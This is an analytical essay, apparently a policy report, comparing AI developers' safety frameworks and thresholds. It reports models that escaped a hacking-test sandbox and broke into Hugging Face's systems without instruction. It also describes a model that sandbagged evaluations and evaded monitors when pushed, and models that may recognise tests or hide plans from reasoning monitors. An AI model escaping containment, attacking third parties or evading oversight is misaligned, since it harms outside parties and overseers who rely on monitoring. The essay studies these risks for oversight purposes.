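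With its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 per cent for Sol. In its standard form, it completed 2.4 per cent of requests to write a proof-of-concept attack, compared with 92 per cent under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for vetted defenders. OpenAI was therefore relying on these restrictions to keep the ability from most users when it released the model (OpenAI's *Safety overview*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might also stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

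The system card also gives a much fuller threat model than the framework. OpenAI considered three catastrophes: an attack that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and a major intrusion into international finance "with multibillion-dollar consequences". For each, it assessed whether Astra would reduce the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needs, for both small groups and well-resourced ones.

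This is far clearer than the phrase "unilateral actors" about who might do what with Astra. But the evidence only partly matches the scenarios. The two expert-led tests targeted a browser and an operating system, not industrial controls. The financial scenario may also fall below OpenAI's own bar, since a $5 billion loss would count as multibillion but is only a fortieth of $200 billion.

### Did the threat model have the right actor?

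According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, two models were taking internal hacking tests in July 2026 when they got out of their isolated environment and broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. There was no malicious user. OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards so that the test results would show the models' full ability. A research model that OpenAI used only internally was responsible for much of the activity, and Sol, which OpenAI rates High, was also involved.

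OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* notes that the models had no instructions to target Hugging Face. They were trying to solve the tests. OpenAI at first understood the incident mainly as a security problem. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, also from OpenAI, attributes the intrusion to models that resorted to misaligned strategies when tasks were hard.

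OpenAI's 2025 framework already covered this actor, since it considered two main ways harm can come about, through a malicious user or through a misaligned model acting by itself. Cybersecurity is the only category whose listed safeguards for the High level include protection against misalignment. The Critical threshold describes an ability, so it applies to a model no matter who directs the attack. OpenAI therefore didn't have to reword it after the break-in.

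The framework was much less accurate about how and when such a model would cause harm. At the High level, OpenAI worried that a model might bypass its technical safeguards, which would make other risks harder to track. At the Critical level, "unilateral actors" most naturally refers to people. Neither entry describes a model that has no hostile purpose but attacks an outside company because doing so might help it finish a task.

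The bigger gap was in timing, because the High safeguards against misalignment were for "large-scale internal deployment" and the models escaped during a test. The framework calls for testing versions of a model that rarely refuse, with the best available tools, since a determined attacker might obtain something similar. This is sensible for measuring misuse, but it means that OpenAI runs a model in its most dangerous form before it knows how dangerous the model is. OpenAI believes, from later testing, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in, but they were not in place during the test.

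For Astra, OpenAI treated misuse and unauthorised action by the model as separate pathways, and applied the second to internal development as well as public use. Its list of actions to prevent now includes acting against a live third-party target without a trusted user's explicit authorisation, which is close to what happened to Hugging Face.

A threshold based on ability leaves out whether a model is inclined to attack. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had gone wrong, with decoy targets in the surrounding systems. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56 per cent of runs. Astra, which is much more capable at hacking, never did. OpenAI later added a caution to the system card that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

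The chance of an accidental break-in depends on both factors:

P(break-in) = P(model tries) × P(attempt succeeds)

In an invented example, a High model tries to break in during 50 per cent of hard tasks and succeeds in 2 per cent of its attempts, while a Critical model tries in 1 per cent of tasks and succeeds in 40 per cent of its attempts. The High model then breaks in once in every 100 tasks, and the Critical model once in every 250. Ranking the models by ability still gives the right order of risk for misuse, because a malicious user supplies the intention, but it can give the wrong order for accidents.

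Google's cyber level would help less with this kind of incident. Google classes cyberattacks as misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model that it has released or that someone has stolen. For a model at the cyber level, it requires deployment safeguards only before external release. A model that breaks into another company by itself would instead come under Google's provisions for misalignment. Those cover high-risk internal deployments but not further development, so a test like the one from which OpenAI's models escaped could fall outside both sets of requirements.

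## AI research automation: stating a harm that works through other harms

Automated AI research is an unusual entry in a list of severe harms because it hurts nobody directly. A biological weapon kills people, and a cyberattack can cut off a city's water, but a model that finds a better way to train its successor only produces a better model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still give this ability its own thresholds, and Google recommends its strictest security for it. The companies worry about what the better models would do, or what would happen if those models arrived too quickly.

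The five parts of a threat statement fit AI research automation badly. There may be no hostile actor, since the developer's own staff are using the model as intended. The obstacle is the limited time of skilled researchers, which nobody designed as a protection. The AI adds speed. The outcome is more capable AI, which the company is already trying to build. The baseline is the pace of progress without AI's help, which nobody can observe once all the researchers are using AI.

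### How faster research could lead to harm

The frameworks' main concern about automating AI research is that it would bring other dangers sooner. Anthropic writes in version 3.4 of its policy that it could speed up progress until all the policy's other threats "(and more) develop very quickly". Google similarly says that someone who stole a model capable of automating AI research could use it to reach other dangerous capabilities. Amazon's threshold refers to faster development of weapons and hacking methods. A model that can't help a terrorist today could therefore still pose a risk by helping to build a model that can.

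Safeguards and governance could also fall behind. OpenAI's entry for Critical self-improvement describes new risks emerging faster than its oversight can identify and deal with them. Google is concerned about society's ability to adapt to powerful models and govern them. The same concern was Anthropic's original reason for having a research threshold.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that models normally take 24 months to go from the first signs of a new ability to a dangerous level, and that a developer needs 12 months from those first signs to build safeguards. The safeguards are ready a year early. If progress doubles in speed, the dangerous level arrives after 12 months, just as the safeguards are ready. At five times the original pace, it arrives in less than five months, more than seven months before the safeguards. AI could speed up work on safeguards too, but it can do little to speed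 up legislation.

Power could shift between states or companies. Anthropic's threshold is meant for fields in which fast progress could rapidly disrupt "the global balance of power". A company whose models improved its research, which in turn improved its models, could pull far ahead of its rivals and the governments that regulate it. In 2024 Anthropic also thought automated AI research might be an early sign that AI could soon automate research in other fields.

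Finally, AI systems with harmful goals could shape their successors. Anthropic deals with this mainly under its separate threshold for misaligned AI, which describes systems that could manipulate the training of later systems and the evidence about their safety. Under automated research, it adds the related problem that AI might by then be doing much of the analysis behind the company's own risk assessments, so it recommends considering whether AI systems have tampered with key evidence. OpenAI mentions loss of human control among the risks that might emerge too fast. Google now treats AI research and misalignment as one domain.

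A research threshold is useful even if biological weapons and cyberattacks have their own thresholds. Those thresholds depend on the developer testing often enough and having time to respond, and automated AI research could shorten that time. Google's alert thresholds, for example, are supposed to warn it before a model reaches a critical level, and a warning that used to come a year ahead might come only a few months ahead. A research threshold also gives some protection against dangers that nobody has listed.

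### Replacing researchers or speeding up progress

Developers mainly measure automated research by whether AI could do the researchers' jobs or whether it is speeding up overall progress.

| Threshold | What the AI must do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | What the researchers had in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Work as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the usual time, sustained for several months | The pace of 2024 |
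| Google, acceleration | Make AI progress substantially faster | Historical rates |
| Google, automation | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities | Roughly the same cost |
| Anthropic, replacement | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers | Up to five times the cost |
| Anthropic, pace | Double the rate of AI progress, or be expected to | The rate Anthropic would otherwise expect, and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much |

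Anthropic considers its threshold met if either of two tests is satisfied. The replacement test can be met by AI that costs more than the researchers it replaces. If Anthropic's researchers cost, say, $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $4 billion would pass. Those models might not reach Google's automation level, which requires a cost similar to that of the human team. But Google's phrase "any team" could mean a single team, in which case a model might reach Google's level long before it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers. If "any team" means every team, the two tests are much closer.

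The pace tests differ more. OpenAI's Critical level requires progress at five times the 2024 pace, while Anthropic's threshold requires only a doubling. If AI tripled the pace of a company's research, the company would meet Anthropic's pace test but not OpenAI's. Google gives no figure, so it would have to decide whether twice the historical rate counts as "substantially" faster.

OpenAI defines its High level by how much help researchers get rather than by the pace of progress, and a lot of help may speed up progress only modestly.

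Meta has no threshold for research ability itself. AI research is hard to place on a list of catastrophes, so Meta includes it under one of the failures of control it wants to prevent, in which AI development moves too fast for anyone to evaluate a model's safety before deployment. This approach describes the harm more directly than OpenAI's or Google's levels do, but it covers only one way faster research could be dangerous. It also requires Meta to assess its testing as well as its model, because slow testing could cause the same failure.

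The highest level of Microsoft's autonomy category is the automation of all AI research. Amazon's only research threshold is also full automation, so neither company's threshold clearly covers a model that makes human researchers much faster without replacing them. xAI's four risk domains and NVIDIA's four hazards don't include AI research.

### Why a ninefold gain becomes 81-fold

In a footnote to its pace test, Anthropic explains what doubling the rate of progress means. It imagines a normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power for training and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these produce a ninefold gain in "effective" compute:

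yearly gain = growth in compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency = 3 × 3 = 9

Doubling the rate means making two normal years of progress in one. Each year's ninefold gain multiplies the last, so the total gain is 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 18.

Anthropic stresses that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity. Researchers mostly improve the algorithms, while growth in computing power depends on money, chips and data centres. If compute still triples in Anthropic's example, the algorithms have to improve 27-fold for the combined gain to reach 81-fold. Algorithms normally improve threefold a year in this example, so that is three years of algorithmic progress in one.

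Researchers can't triple the pace of algorithmic progress just by working three times as fast, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. In this model, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, estimates that doubling overall progress would at first require making researchers four to nine times as fast. The figure might now be about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

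The same model shows how little a doubling of productivity might achieve. With twice the labour, algorithmic progress speeds up by a factor of about 1.4 (√2). Over a year the algorithms improve 4.7-fold instead of threefold, and the total gain is about 14-fold:

3 × 3^1.41 ≈ 14

That is roughly 1.2 times the normal pace of progress, well short of double. The exact figure depends on the model's assumptions, which may be wrong, but any model in which experiments are a bottleneck will give a similar kind of result.

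Measuring output can mislead in the same way. Kwa, also at METR, argues that faster coding can raise output only so far if other work is a strict bottleneck. For example, if researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and every project needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, making coding instantaneous would at most double their output. The extra code may also be less valuable. Researchers might try twice as many ideas but find good ones only slightly more often.

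### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic has had a research threshold since October 2024 and has reworded it four times.

| Version | Threshold | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Automate the work of an entry-level researcher, or dramatically speed up "effective scaling" | AI could advance faster than anyone could evaluate the risks |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | The same two abilities as separate thresholds | To clarify which abilities require more than ASL-3 safeguards |
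| 3.0 (February 2026) | Entry-level threshold removed; two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year | Part of the complete rewrite |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities | The previous wording could have meant researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Double both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much | To exclude cases in which progress is steady or slowing |

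The 2025 split made sense because the two abilities could require very different protection. A company might be able to automate a junior researcher's work years before its overall progress doubled.

Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic said readers could take this to mean either doubling the growth of AI capabilities or doubling what researchers get done, and in version 3.1 it chose the growth of capabilities. On its website, Anthropic called this a minor update that didn't significantly change the policy's substance, but it acknowledged in the changelog that the new definition involved "some substantive changes" to match the original intent.

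The earlier policies support Anthropic's account of that intent. The 2025 version had already defined the faster pace in terms of effective training compute, which Anthropic estimated had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, or roughly 1,000-fold over two years. The faster pace therefore could not have meant a gain in productivity. Still, anyone who had read version 3.0 as referring to productivity would have expected Anthropic to act much sooner.

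Version 3.4 changed what the pace of progress is compared with. Suppose that AI progress used to bring a ninefold gain each year, and that a shortage of chips and good ideas would now cut it to threefold, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, since two years of threefold gains equal one ninefold gain, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this should not count, because it wants the threshold to detect the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which each improvement speeds up the next, and a steady pace might never accelerate.

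Measuring the pace of progress fits some of the dangers better than others. If progress is no faster than before, biological and cyber threats won't arrive any sooner, and regulators will have as much time as before. But AI systems could do most of the research without speeding it up, and they would have just as much opportunity to give their successors harmful goals. The threshold for misaligned AI probably covers that case, and the replacement test would apply if AI could do all the work.

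The new wording also changes the baseline. Version 3.0 used the average rate of progress from 2018 to 2024, whereas version 3.4 uses the fastest rate that lasted for at least three generations of models. When progress has been uneven, doubling that rate requires faster progress than doubling the average.

Two parts of the wording make the threshold easier to meet. Expecting a doubling is enough, even if Anthropic hasn't observed one. AI also doesn't have to account for all the extra speed, as long as it is plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

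### The early evidence

Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found it inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its own staff, and METR criticised its small sample, the framing of the questions and the lack of detail in the possible answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

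METR's more basic objection was that Anthropic had concentrated on full automation and missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. This omission is central to the threat model because safeguards can fall behind whether or not humans are still involved. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators, which can show a change before its full effects arrive. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had other, unpublished evidence, including internal monitoring for acceleration.

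According to The Next Web, Anthropic's next Risk Report came out on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July. The revised threshold had taken effect only a week before that cut-off. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2.

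In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed what it called Anthropic's "early warning threshold". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

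METR was right about this. In Anthropic's ninefold example, a speed-up of 1.97 gives a yearly gain of about 76-fold, compared with 81-fold for an exact doubling. No available measurement can distinguish the two. Anthropic's public statement may have been literally consistent with its central estimate, but it made the company sound much further from the threshold than it thought it was.

### METR's estimate of the speed-up

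On the same day, METR published a second document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an 11-week study of the company. METR's staff examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, but did not use the models themselves. They also interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

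Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. This range is very wide. On the scale of Anthropic's example, 1.3 would mean a 17-fold gain each year and 3 would mean a 729-fold gain.

Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Brinsa reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval allows for uncertainty in each model's score but not for the choice of models. Different assumptions about task difficulty gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. Lorica notes that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included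 models from other companies.

Anthropic had progressed relatively slowly for a time before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. Version 3.4 requires comparison with the fastest sustained period, so an apparent doubling from a slow baseline might not meet the test. But METR found that newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

METR also had to estimate how much of the speed-up came from AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. Other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest. METR thought that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. This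 is less than a doubling, but Anthropic's test requires only that the doubling be substantially due to automation.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but the figure is close to the tenfold speed-up that Cotra's model would require for a doubling of progress. The clarification in version 3.1 matters because, if the threshold were a doubling of researchers' productivity, these answers would put Anthropic far beyond it.

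Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR quotes Anthropic as saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a commercial concern, but it also follows from the threat model, since publishing methods that speed up AI research could help bring about the harm. A company could use the same argument to withhold almost any evidence about how close it is to the threshold.

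Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found METR's conclusions unsurprising and pointed out that Anthropic had already published lower estimates. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released about six weeks earlier, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. He notes that public models alone could suggest that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate, but that results from internal models rule this out. Outsiders who can test only released models are therefore always working from old evidence about this threat.

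### The announcement of 10 November

In early November, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra wrote on 6 November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. Four days later, Zinner reports, Anthropic amended the prospectus again to declare the threshold met, and said it was not relying on "what we have observed from current models".

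Anthropic could say this because the test includes expected progress. Without the words "or expect", Anthropic would have had to show that a doubling had already happened, and METR's range of estimates suggests nobody could have shown this convincingly. A threshold based only on observed progress would also give a late warning, because the acceleration could be well under way by the time several generations of models had confirmed the faster pace. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

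A drawback is that outsiders can't easily check an expectation, because they don't know which future models Anthropic had in mind, what it expects them to do, or how confident it is. Another company with the same evidence could expect slightly less and announce nothing.

The practical effect is also unclear. Anthropic promises a full outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that crosses the research threshold, but it still placed Claude Mythos 5.2 below that threshold, with some uncertainty. A pace test is hard to apply to a single model, which doesn't have a rate of progress. The next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, should show how Anthropic interprets the test.

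### Did Anthropic move the line?

Anthropic changed its research threshold three times in the nine months before it announced that it had met the threshold. Each change removed a way its models might have crossed it earlier. In February, Anthropic dropped the threshold for entry-level research work, two weeks after admitting that crossing it was becoming hard to rule out. In April, it excluded the reading based on productivity. In July, it excluded progress that was merely faster than it would have been without AI. It is reasonable to suspect that Anthropic moved the threshold to stay below it.

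Anthropic says that the concept was hard to define and that discussion kept exposing problems with the wording. In the changelog, it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". This explanation is convincing for April, because the older policies had measured growth in effective compute. It is also fairly convincing for July, because AI that keeps progress going is different from AI that accelerates it, and Anthropic explained which one it meant and why.

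The timing of the July revision is harder to defend. Anthropic's central estimate in August was so close to 2 that a small difference in definition could have decided whether its models crossed the threshold. Anthropic could have published its finding under both wordings to show readers whether the revision made a difference.

Anthropic's announcement in November is the best evidence against the charge that it rewrote the threshold to avoid crossing it. If that was the aim, the company gained four months at most, then declared the threshold met without waiting for a model that clearly met it. But the announcement was not entirely voluntary. METR had just published an estimate of about two, and a company that is selling shares has strong legal reasons to tell investors about a foreseeable change in its obligations.

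The explanation covers the February change least well. Anthropic could have clarified the higher threshold without removing the entry-level one. The removal also ended its promise of an affirmative case on safety, though it kept reporting on sabotage. Given what its staff said about the models by October, the company probably could not have kept ruling out the entry-level threshold for long. In version 3.4, Anthropic writes that it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with less demanding safeguards. The threshold it had removed five months before was earlier and, though difficult to measure, easier to measure than the pace of AI progress.

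## Loss of control, manipulation and other harms without a settled threshold

Anthropic and OpenAI can measure automated research against a rate of progress. For several other harms that they and Google take seriously, the companies have no threshold that a test could clearly show a model has crossed. These harms include AI systems escaping human control, mass manipulation and, at OpenAI, nuclear weapons. The companies mostly keep them in their frameworks provisionally, leaving the thresholds to be decided later.

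### Provisional forms

Google has set a threshold for harmful manipulation but labels it exploratory. Google would still treat a model that reached this level much like one that reached its critical levels for CBRN weapons or cyberattacks.

Anthropic has used a checkpoint at which it had to test a model further and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but did not yet have to apply those safeguards.

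OpenAI commits to studying the abilities in its Research Categories but sets no threshold for them. Meta takes a similar approach to the outcomes it marks for investigation. OpenAI makes an ability a Research Category if it can't yet measure the ability rigorously, or if the ability does no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against other harms. Sandbagging is an example of the second kind, because a model that hides its skill at virology does no direct harm by hiding it, but OpenAI might then release the model without the protections it needs.

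Some Research Categories may be permanent. Sandbagging, for example, wouldn't necessarily become a Tracked Category if there were better tests for it. OpenAI doesn't list that as a response, and instead plans to change how it handles the other categories. If it finds that a model can undermine safeguards, its argument that those safeguards are sufficient has to account for this.

### Three descriptions of losing control

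OpenAI's compliance framework defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The three companies' own frameworks describe different parts of this danger.

| Wording | Cause | Setting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, stealth and situational awareness | A model that can find out relevant details of its situation and get around basic oversight | Not stated | Google can't rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control |
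| Anthropic, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | AI with a moderate ability to pursue goals by itself and deceive people | People rely on the AI heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets | Sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe |
| OpenAI, long-range autonomy | A model that can carry out a long series of actions, including tricking people where necessary | No human directs the model | A harm from another category, such as a cyberattack |
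| OpenAI, undermining safeguards | A model able and inclined to deceive, collude with the models that oversee it, or plant flaws in safety code | The model is under safeguards | The safeguards fail |

Anthropic is the most specific about the setting. It expects the threshold to apply first inside major AI companies and later perhaps in governments. It used to call the threshold "high-stakes sabotage opportunities", which was arguably the better name because the definition covers AI that someone deliberately directed towards sabotage as well as AI that acquired the goal by accident. A model that carried out a corrupt engineer's plan would count, though few people would call it misaligned.

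The outcome Anthropic describes is the hardest to test for, because the catastrophe might come years after the sabotage. While the risk is only plausible, the argument Anthropic asks developers to make can rest mainly on what the AI cannot do. Later, the argument would probably also need internal restrictions, monitoring, and evidence that the AI is not inclined to deceive or sabotage its users. Anthropic sets out the detailed pathways in its Risk Report. It promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose much greater misalignment risks than any it has already analysed publicly.

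Google's description ends at the point where human control is undermined. The tracked level corresponds roughly to the lower of Google's two 2025 levels for "instrumental reasoning", a model's ability to work out what would help it achieve its aims. Google has dropped the upper level, at which automated monitoring would no longer be adequate.

That omission matters because Google may rely on monitoring a model's written reasoning at the tracked level, and a model could learn to keep its plans out of that reasoning. Google could still identify the problem through its periodic risk assessments, which cover how well the safeguards work.

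### When the model can recognise the test

When a developer tests a model for deception, the deception itself may affect the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer runs 20 independent tests for sabotage, each with a 30 per cent chance of exposing a model that is inclined to sabotage. The chance that at least one test exposes it is 99.9 per cent (1 − 0.7²⁰), so a clean result would be very reassuring. If the model usually recognises the tests and behaves well, the chance per test might fall to 2 per cent. The 20 tests would then expose it only about 33 per cent of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰), and a clean result would be weak evidence of safety.

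Google's "cannot rule out" wording suits this problem. But Google can still accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have the inclinations that would make it dangerous, and that is harder to judge if the model recognises when it is being tested.

OpenAI has a rougher version of the same idea. Its compliance framework sorts loss of control into three tiers by how well a model works alone and how well it deceives:

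| Tier | Ability to work alone | Ability to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks reliably, but below the level of expert humans | Deceives only in narrow scenarios with heavy prompting |
| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably evades several methods of detection, including monitoring of its reasoning |
| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, for extended periods | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is evading control |

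OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. The tiers combine two abilities that may not develop together. A model that worked like an expert but hid its intentions poorly would meet half the description of tier 2, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it would classify such a model.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and could sometimes evade the internal monitors when asked. These tests show what Astra can do under pressure, not what it is inclined to do unprompted. OpenAI responded by monitoring for misalignment whenever the public version of Astra uses tools, which takes significant computing power. OpenAI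 could therefore act on a Research Category without a threshold for it, but outsiders could not have known from the framework that this evidence would lead to this safeguard.

### Autonomous replication

Anthropic turned its 2023 replication threshold into a checkpoint because, it said, the abilities the threshold specified did not justify ASL-3 safeguards. This left open whether a more capable replicating model would. Anthropic never set a higher threshold, and version 3.4 of its policy mentions replication only in the changelog.

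OpenAI also lowered the status of replication in 2025. Anthropic had done so because it thought it understood the threat better, but OpenAI did so because its threat models for replication and long-range autonomy were not yet mature enough. The essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* strongly objects to OpenAI's change, arguing that autonomy was already emerging rapidly and that RepliBench, a benchmark published the same month, showed that models were close to being able to replicate.

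OpenAI also defines replication very narrowly. The model must be able to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together amount to severe harm, all without using abilities from any Tracked Category. A model that spread by hacking into servers would fall outside the definition, because hacking is a cybersecurity ability. A model that rented servers with money from fraud might still meet it. The restriction avoids counting the same danger twice, but it excludes one of the most obvious ways a model could spread. OpenAI would have to deal with that case under cybersecurity, where its thresholds describe the ability to attack but not the difficulty of shutting down thousands of copies.

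### Manipulation

OpenAI had four levels for persuasion in 2023. It removed them in April 2025 and did not make persuasion a Research Category. Five months later, Google added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, in a way that would reasonably result in additional expected harm at severe scale.

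| Question | OpenAI's reasoning | Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Could the harm be severe enough? | Persuasion does not fit the criteria for inclusion | Misuse could reasonably lead to large-scale harm |
| Is the science ready? | Manipulation is a "nascent" risk area, and OpenAI's approach is exploratory | The research is nascent, so the level is exploratory |
| What can society do? | Many of the problems need systemic or societal solutions | Social defences are viable and the harm develops more slowly, so very costly security is not justified |
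| What should the developer do? | Ban political manipulation, investigate misuse and support laws on labelling the origin of AI content | Test for the capability and add safeguards if a model reaches the level |

Google and OpenAI both consider the science immature and expect society to provide part of the defence. Google concludes from this that it can protect the model's weights less strictly than it otherwise might, but OpenAI concludes that persuasion doesn't belong in its framework.

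OpenAI doesn't say which of its five criteria persuasion fails, but in the same sentence it refers to its "specific definition of severe harms", which counts deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a foreign government uses a model to talk to 2 million voters and persuades 1 in 100 to switch from one candidate to the other. Those 20,000 switched votes change the margin by 40,000, enough to overturn a lead of 30,000. This attack kills nobody and damages no property, so it might not count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition. In 2023, however, OpenAI had given dramatic effects on elections as the harm linked to its High level.

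Google's wording can include a stolen election, but the attack might not reach Google's level either. The model changed the votes of only 1 per cent of the people it talked to, and Google doesn't specify whether "substantially" refers to the effect on each person or on the election result.

Shyam Krishna, who researches AI policy at RAND Europe, told Fortune that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider societal and regulatory issue instead of a core risk. Regulation then led OpenAI to cover harmful manipulation in its compliance framework of May 2026, though without tiers. OpenAI argues there that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing before release. This argument is convincing for influence operations, because a test of one conversation can't reveal that someone is running 5,000 fake accounts. But if someone steals a model's weights, OpenAI can't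 monitor how they use the model.

Anthropic has no threshold for people using its models to manipulate the public. Its policy describes manipulation mainly as something AI systems might do to their users or to the evidence about their own safety. Anthropic addresses other concerns through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

### Nuclear and radiological weapons

OpenAI treats nuclear and radiological weapons as one Research Category, though it calls the two risks distinct. The category covers models that meaningfully help someone create a radiological threat, or that help someone develop or get access to a nuclear one without being detected. OpenAI prioritises research on nuclear risks because it expects them to be substantially more severe. If a model had such capabilities, OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards and consider further steps in consultation with the US government.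 Its reasons for not setting a threshold, chiefly that the expertise is secret and fissile material is hard to obtain, apply much better to nuclear weapons than to a radiological device, which could use ordinary explosives to spread stolen radioactive medical material. The compliance framework doesn't supply the missing threshold, because its upper two CBRN tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. Google includes all four kinds of weapon in its CBRN levels, so it has a nuclear threshold in principle, but the wording doesn't distinguish a nuclear bomb from a nerve agent. Anthropic has had no threshold for either nuclear or radiological weapons since February 2026. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* accepts OpenAI's decision on nuclear risk as reasonable prioritisation, despite its objections on replication.

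### Do provisional harms get thresholds later?

| Harm | Provisional form | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, Google | Initial approach, February 2025 | Tracked level since April 2026 |
| Manipulation, Google | Exploratory critical level, September 2025 | Still exploratory |
| Replication, Anthropic | Checkpoint, October 2024 | No threshold or checkpoint |
| Cyber operations, Anthropic | Ability to investigate, 2025 | Removed in February 2026 |
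| Autonomy and undermining safeguards, OpenAI | Research Categories, April 2025 | Still Research Categories; exploratory tiers in the compliance framework |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons, OpenAI | Research Category, April 2025 | Still a Research Category |

Only Google's work on misalignment has led to a settled level in a company's own framework, and that level belongs to the lower of Google's two tiers. Anthropic's two provisional entries no longer appear in its framework. OpenAI wrote tiers for autonomy and deception in a document meant to satisfy California and EU law, but still called most of them exploratory. This suggests that legal requirements influenced OpenAI's decision to write the tiers more than better tests did.

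OpenAI has had an unusually clear reason to promote one of its Research Categories, long-range autonomy. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 came very close to OpenAI's definition of that category because the models carried out a cyberattack that nobody had directed, and it happened outside the laboratory.

OpenAI responded with the wider monitoring and stricter isolation described earlier. In September, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how OpenAI will investigate and disclose such behaviour, and came with six reports of unexpected or concerning conduct from the previous six months. None of these measures requires a capability threshold. They may protect people better than a threshold would have, since a model can misbehave before anyone has decided which level it has reached. But they came after the break-in. The 2025 framework's only firm requirement for long-range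 autonomy is a report on misalignment safeguards, and it applies only to models already rated High or Critical in another area. OpenAI could use the incident to set a threshold for long-range autonomy in the new version of its framework.

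## Where developers publish the reasoning behind their threat models

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers long-range autonomy in a few lines. The best evidence for that concern so far is OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in, which it published in a separate technical report. Other developers also tend to put a threat model's conclusion (the threshold and its safeguards) in the framework and most of the reasoning elsewhere. A reader who wants to know why a threshold exists may have to look through several documents written at different times for different purposes.

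### Reports on models and safeguards

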